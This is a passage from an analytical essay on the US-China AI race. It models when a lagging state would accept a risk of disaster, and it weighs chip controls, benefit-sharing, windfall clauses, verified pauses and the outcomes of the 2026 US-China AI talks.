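Different chip policies could plausibly produce gaps across this whole range. Alexander cites projections for 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The United States would add 31 times as much compute as China if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. It would add only about twice as much if Washington allowed large sales of the best American chips to China.

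Alexander thinks a tenfold lead in compute is worth one to two years. On that scale, a 31-fold lead is worth 18 months to three years, and a twofold lead four to seven months. These ratios count one year's new chips, not each country's total, and copying keeps Chinese models closer than their chips alone would. Still, the estimates imply that controls with many gaps could frighten a laggard but leave it able to win. That would be worse than either strict controls or open sales.

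### Varying the assumptions

The fall from 23% to 3% depends on assumptions that nobody can check. The next table changes them one at a time.

| Assumption | 6 months behind, *d* = 0.5 | 6 months, *d* = 0.1 | 24 months, *d* = 0.5 | 24 months, *d* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 23% | any | 0.4% | 3% |
| A disaster is worth −1 instead of 0 | 8% | 19% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| The leader's finishing date has a spread of 6 months | 10% | any | 1.3% | 12% |
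| The laggard's plans have spreads of 6 and 18 months | 21% | any | 9% | 82% |
| The laggard's plans have spreads of 12 and 36 months | 13% | any | 23% | any |

The combined change from 6 months and 0.5 to 24 months and 0.1 makes the laggard more cautious in the first two rows and more reckless in the other three. The result reverses once both of the laggard's spreads are about 40% larger than in the original example. Whether a 24-month gap is safe therefore depends on how much luck is involved in AI development, and the spreads in the example are only illustrations.

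If *d* stays the same, widening the gap makes the laggard more cautious in every row except the last, where luck matters so much that a 24-month gap is only moderate. The effect of *d* is more reliable, because at any given gap a laggard that expects less from a safe defeat should accept more risk, whatever the other assumptions.

The table also covers only gambles that speed up the laggard. An attack that destroyed the leader's data centres could remove a 24-month lead as completely as a 6-month one, so a wide gap gives much less protection against sabotage than against reckless development. The controls reduce what China would lose if Taiwan's chip factories stopped working, since China already gets few of the best chips made there.

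### While the gap is still widening

A laggard that has fallen far behind has few useful gambles left, but it first has to pass through smaller gaps, when more gambles are still useful. A ruler can change their mind about American intentions in a day, but a shortage of new chips takes longer to have an effect. McGuire says that if the United States sold China chips and then stopped, the effect would take a few years to appear.

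Suppose the laggard advances half as fast as the leader. Its lag then grows by one month every two months, so it takes two years to grow from 6 months to 18. If *d* fell to 0.1 when the controls began, the laggard would be more willing to gamble than before for nearly all of those two years.

A far-sighted laggard would consider where it will be at the end of the race rather than where it is now, but that could make it gamble sooner. Suppose a laggard 6 months behind expects to catch up if it waits, which would give it a 50% chance of winning. Gambling now would give it only a 25% chance, so it should wait. If export controls then remove any hope of catching up, waiting almost never wins, and gambling now raises its chance of winning by 25 percentage points. Its view of defeat hasn't changed, so *d* is still 0.5, but it should now accept up to a 25% chance of disaster.

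*The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* cites Institute for Progress research suggesting that remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI compute. The November rule may not remove all of that, because it requires licenses for supplying chips but not for renting access to them. A bill to cover renting passed the House by 369 votes to 22 in January but still needs Senate approval.

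By the earlier nine-month formula, losing a quarter of its compute would set China back almost four months. Going from 6 months behind to 10 would lower the acceptable risk from 23% to 13% if *d* stayed at 0.5. But if the loss convinced Beijing that *d* was below about 0.37, the rule would make a gamble more attractive than before. So a modest tightening of the controls could backfire without lowering a ruler's estimate of *d* very much. At a *d* of 0.9, which fits China's published plans better, the acceptable risk is only 2.6% at 6 months and 1.5% at 10.

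Relaxing the controls has a similar problem in reverse. If the United States resumed large sales while Beijing still expected to be dominated, the gap would shrink before Beijing's fear did. In the first table, cutting the gap from 24 months to 6 at a *d* of 0.1 raises the acceptable risk from 3% to any level. Reversals like those over the H20 also give Beijing little reason to expect new supply to last.

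### How far the oil embargo of 1941 is a guide

Japan's response to the embargo shows how dangerous it can be when a state is falling behind. Its leaders thought their chances would only get worse if they waited, and a Chinese ruler who expected the compute gap to keep widening might reason the same way.

The comparison with the 1941 oil embargo on Japan fails in several respects. Japan's fleet couldn't sail without oil, whereas a country's army and economy can keep working through a shortage of AI chips. Oil is also used up when it's burned, while the chips China already has will keep working for years. Japan could hope to seize new oil fields, but if China risked nuclear war to seize Taiwan's chip factories, they would soon need machines and parts from American, Dutch and Japanese companies. China could deny those factories to the United States more easily than it could use them itself.

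China's position could be worse than Japan's in one respect. Japan might have got its oil back by withdrawing from China, although its leaders doubted such a deal would last. If the United States always aims for the largest possible lead, as McGuire recommends, no Chinese concession would end the controls.

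## How to reduce a losing state's reason to gamble

A losing state should accept an added chance of disaster only up to *g*(1 − *d*)/*d*, where *g* is how much the gamble raises its chance of winning and *d* is the value of a safe defeat. Anyone who wants to prevent the gamble can therefore try to lower *g* or raise *d*.

The earlier gamble increases the chance of winning by 5 percentage points (*g*). Raising *d* from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the largest risk worth accepting for that gamble from 45% to 5%. If *d* stayed at 0.1, making the gamble less likely to work would have the same effect only if *g* fell from 5 points to about 0.6.

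No one can step in early to stop a losing state from gambling, as supervisors can with a weak bank. But the leading state can protect its models from theft and its data centres from sabotage. This makes both gambles less likely to work and gives the rival no new reason to fear defeat. Chip controls can also lower *g*, but they may lower *d* too.

Since *d* is the laggard's own estimate, a promise helps only as far as the laggard believes it. Suppose the leader promises terms that would make defeat worth 0.5 to the laggard, but defeat would be worth only 0.1 if the leader broke the promise.

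| Chance, in the laggard's view, that the leader keeps its promise | Value of a safe defeat | Largest added chance of disaster worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 | 45% |
| 25% | 0.2 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.3 | 12% |
| 75% | 0.4 | 7.5% |
| 100% | 0.5 | 5% |

A promise that the laggard thinks has a 50% chance of being kept achieves more than four-fifths of the reduction that a fully believed promise would. The largest improvement comes from raising that chance from zero to 25%, which may also be the hardest step between rivals.

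### What a leader could share

Benefit-sharing means helping other countries get some of the economic and social gains from AI. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three forms: sharing resources, access and profits. According to GovAI, the research centre that published their full report in 2025, calls for benefit-sharing usually appeal to aims such as inclusive growth and technological self-determination.

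Preventing a gamble is a different aim, and it requires giving the benefits to the state that might gamble, even if other countries are poorer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) comes closer to this aim because it considers sharing benefits as a way to persuade states that are not at the forefront to join a safety treaty. It also describes a proposal for an international body that would certify states that meet safety standards. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This could put strong pressure on smaller countries, but only after the United States and China had agreed to something similar.

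| What the leader shares | When it can deliver | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Mostly after it has won | The winner may refuse to pay |
| Access to its models | During the race | The laggard may distil them, and the leader can cut off access |
| Compute | During the race | The laggard can use it to gamble |
| Safety knowledge | During the race | It does little to make defeat more tolerable |

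Giving chips to the laggard could backfire. In the finishing-date example, a laggard 24 months behind with a *d* of 0.1 should accept a risk of up to about 3%. If a large supply of chips raised its *d* to 0.5 but also cut its lag to 6 months, that limit would rise to 23%. If *d* rose to 0.5 but the lag fell only to 18 months, the limit would be 2.3%, slightly lower than without the chips.

The leader could instead keep the chips at home and rent them to the laggard, or offer supervised access to its best models. It could then withdraw access if the laggard misused it. But the laggard would know that the leader could cut it off, so the offer would reassure it less.

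A state gives up less by sharing safety knowledge, which could make a gamble less dangerous even if it didn't prevent one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines the risks that joint safety research might make a rival's AI more capable, reveal sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm. Making AI safer may also lead a state to deploy it sooner.

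All these forms of sharing work less well if a ruler cares more about rank than income, because two countries can't both come first. Suppose a ruler gets 0.7 of the value of victory from being first and 0.3 from the income it brings. Even if the leading state handed over all of that income, the value of defeat would rise by only 0.3.

LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the United States and China would probably both be better off if they called off the race and obtained decisive AI systems at the same time, which would preserve the balance of power. Neither would then have to rely on the other's generosity after losing. But a leading state confident of winning has little reason to agree unless it fears a disaster or an attack before it wins.

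### Pledging the winnings in advance

*The Windfall Clause* (2019), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donate a large share of any extremely high profits, meaning profits they could earn only through a breakthrough that transforms the economy. Since any one company is unlikely to earn such profits, the promise costs little to make.

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to spread the benefits of AI, but Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show that the clause could also make a race safer. They add it to the 2013 race model, in which the leader cuts its safety work just enough to stay ahead. Let τ be the share of the winnings that the winner gives away. Let *w* measure how much worse it is for a competitor to see the money go to the chosen causes than to win it, on the same scale as enmity. The pledge then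 multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*).

The table applies this to a race with a capability gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, where *w* is 0.2.

| Share pledged | Enmity after the pledge | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Laggard's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 16% | 0.71 | 0.54 |

The leader does better by giving away most of its winnings, because doing so makes it much more likely to survive and enjoy the rest. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain the most from signing a clause that commits them to this when the race is most dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. The clause could be written to take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company gives up money while its rivals keep theirs.

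But the pledge has no effect if the laggard doesn't value the causes that receive the money. If *w* is 1, enmity stays at 1 for any pledge short of the whole prize. Donations to global health might appeal to a company's founders, but they would mean little to a ruler who expects to lose power.

The winner may also break its word. Bova and colleagues note that a company with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A victorious superpower would have even less to fear from a court. The same commitment problem makes rulers distrust promises that they will be safe after giving up power. The problem is worst when the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, because the winner then needs nothing from the loser.

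Suppose the leader will win unless the laggard gambles, and the gamble has a 5% chance of giving the laggard victory and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Both sides value victory at 1, a safe defeat at 0.1 and a disaster at 0. The gamble lowers the leader's expected payoff from 1 to about 0.76, so the leader should be willing to give up as much as 0.24 in a bargain that prevents it.

The laggard will refuse this gamble if its *d* rises from 0.1 to just over 0.2. If it fully trusts the leader, a promise worth a little more than 0.1 is enough. If it thinks the leader is only 25% likely to pay, the leader would have to promise 0.4, which is more than it gains by preventing the gamble. In this example, no deal is possible unless the laggard thinks the leader is at least 41% likely to pay.

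### Trading knowledge for restraint

Rivals need less trust to keep a pact if each can retaliate as soon as the other cheats. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a pact in *The IAEA Solution*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries that have given up nuclear weapons to use civilian nuclear technology.

In the model, two states do AI research. Each discovery brings ordinary benefits and may turn out to be the breakthrough that ends the race. Research also occasionally causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap stays the same. If either state cheats, both go back to racing permanently.

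The leader is then certain to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

Sharing knowledge with the laggard would work better than paying it cash, because shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough for its threat to race to remain credible. If the leader paid in instalments, the laggard would fall behind until it could no longer threaten to race, and the leader would then stop paying. If the leader paid everything at the start, the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

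Whether the states can avoid a race depends on the gap and on how much they gain from ordinary AI advances.

| Benefits of ordinary AI | Gaps at which the states can avoid a race | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Any gap that is wide enough | A distant laggard gives up, or the leader shares knowledge to prevent accidents |
| Moderate, with high stakes in the final breakthrough | Only a middle range | A close laggard would rather race, and a distant one is no threat to the leader |
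| Very high | None | At every gap, at least one state prefers to race |

In one example from the middle row, the pact holds only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries (about five rounds of research) behind. The laggard would break the pact if it were only one discovery behind, and the leader would break it if the gap were three or more. Raising the stakes of the breakthrough makes the leader more willing to cooperate with a laggard that is further behind, because the leader has more to lose in a race.

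Stafford and Trager also show that the pact can work with imperfect monitoring. The laggard has already conceded the breakthrough, so it loses little if the leader hides some progress. The leader can tolerate small-scale cheating by the laggard because a serious effort to catch up would require hiring and purchases that are hard to hide.

Nobody can say whether a lag of four to eight months falls within the middle range, because the model's discoveries don't correspond to months of real AI progress. The model also leaves out what the laggard can learn without a pact. Chinese companies already read American papers and distil American AI models, so Washington has less knowledge left to trade than the leader in the model.

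A greater problem is that the pact requires the laggard to guarantee its rival's victory. The game ends at the breakthrough with a fixed loss for the losing state, and the winner makes no further choices that the loser could influence. A ruler who expects to be dominated after the breakthrough would need some other protection before accepting the pact.

The nuclear precedent is encouraging but limited. Only nine of the roughly 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons have done so. Stafford and Trager think help with civilian nuclear technology was important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine not to develop or keep them. But protection by nuclear-armed allies also restrained some countries, and critics worry that civilian help has spread weapons technology. Neither Egypt nor Ukraine was competing with the United States for first place. Ukraine's case also shows that promises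 can be broken, since Russia pledged in 1994 to respect its borders and later invaded it.

### Reassuring a rival's rulers

If Chinese rulers mainly fear losing power, a promise about how the United States would use its AI may matter more to them than money. Brundage and Werner recommend telling China's leaders that the United States doesn't intend to undermine their authority or use AI to intrude on other countries. They think this would give Chinese leaders more room to take precautions.

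Promises alone are weak evidence, because a leader planning to dominate its rival would make them too. A costly signal is an action that would require a hostile leader to give up much more than a peaceful one. Suppose the laggard thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the leader's promises are sincere. Suppose also that a sincere leader would always take a certain step, while an insincere one would take it only one time in five. After seeing the step, the laggard should raise its estimate to about 63%. In the earlier example, that lowers the risk it should accept from 20% to about 9%. If every leader would take the step, the laggard learns nothing from it.

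Brundage and Werner propose a signal that might be costly in this sense. They want the US government to pay for large-scale repairs to security flaws in open-source software, to show that it isn't racing recklessly towards an AI war with China and that American leadership can benefit everyone. Repairing these flaws would deprive a government planning cyberattacks of some of its own weapons. But it could fix only the minor flaws and keep the most useful ones for itself.

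Even a sincere promise may not last. An American president can't stop a successor from reversing a policy, and a future government may want to use an advantage that the present one has promised not to.

Inspectors can count chips and audit data centres, but they can't check a promise about what a government would do after winning. Brundage and Werner expect any agreement to depend on tracking the use of compute. They suggest learning from the Joint Verification Experiment, a Cold War project for checking compliance with nuclear treaties.

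Gan works out how long inspections could support a pause in which both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Their compute keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarts can catch up and the less time its rival has to respond.

In his example, a laggard that secretly restarts at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch the leader, but one that restarts two years later needs only 5.7. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause, and from then on the monitoring required to deter a secret restart costs more than the countries gain from cooperating.

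| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | No pause is possible |

These estimates in months depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, but the direction of the result is useful. A long pause needs inspections that get cheaper or faster as compute grows. Sharing compute would make inspection harder, because a laggard with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

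Inspection also carries a security risk that Gan's calculation leaves out. Coe and Vaynman, whom he cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can threaten a country's security. For example, a state that audits a rival's data centres also learns where to attack them.

### If the leader slows down

When Dario Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development in September 2026, he faced the obvious objection that a country that restrains its own companies may lose its lead to a foreign rival. Gan also discusses this objection. A laggard would almost certainly keep working while the leader paused, but whether it would also take a desperate risk depends on how much the pause let it catch up.

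The table uses the earlier finishing-date example, with spreads of 3 and 9 months, to show how much a gamble would add to the laggard's chance of winning.

| Lag before the pause | Lag after | Gain from gambling before | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.5 months | 23 points | 24 points |
| 6 months | None | 23 points | 0 |
| 24 months | 12 months | 0.4 points | 9 points |

A pause of a few weeks hardly affects this reason to gamble, but a pause long enough for a close laggard to catch up removes it, because the laggard then has an even chance of winning with its ordinary plan. The leader would have to give up its lead, which it may not be willing to do.

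If a leader with a two-year lead gave up half of it by pausing, however, the laggard would be close enough for a gamble to be useful. At a *d* of 0.5, the risk the laggard should accept would rise from 0.4% to 9%. The pause would have to raise *d* to about 0.96 to bring that risk back to 0.4%.

A pause can raise *d*, partly because a leader that wanted domination above all would be reluctant to give up time, so pausing is evidence of more limited aims. The pause also makes a disaster caused by the leader less likely, so the laggard can expect more from losing. But Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first makes his proposal less reassuring to Beijing, and one company's pause is little evidence of what Washington would do with a victory.

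Some of the race models predict that a leader will pause while its rival races. Gan's example suggests that this can make the world less safe. Some domestic rules lower the chance that the leader's own AI causes a disaster but raise the combined chance of disaster from both countries' AI. This is because they slow the leader late in the race, when catching up would give the laggard very powerful AI.

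The AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, tries to avoid this by having both the United States and China slow down. They would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035, when AI matched the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Each would declare its compute and train models only in data centres that inspectors had audited. The 60-month pause would be almost twice as long as the longest in Gan's table, so the plan needs better monitoring or stronger incentives than his example assumes.

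### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In August, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) judged that prospects for AI diplomacy had improved since the meeting.

The two leaders met again in Washington in September. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it wasn't clear which incidents the channel would cover. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that China confirmed the channel in a one-page statement with few details.

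At a summit in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi urged safeguards at the same summit. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

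Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said after the meeting that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump spoke of joint guardrails but also opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

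The announced terms do little to make defeat in the AI race more tolerable. The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and exchanging testing methods would share some safety knowledge. The military pledge comes closest to reassuring the losing side, but a country could keep humans in charge of every decision and still dominate its rival. None of the terms limits AI development, shares the income from it or lets either side inspect the other's data centres.

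Bessent also said that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Washington had tightened its chip rules the same week.

The trade talks may do more to raise the value of a safe defeat, because a country that expects to keep its foreign markets has something to protect. The two governments plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they have also extended their trade truce, but only until January 10, 2027. To be deterred from risking a disaster, a ruler would need to expect good terms for years after losing the race.
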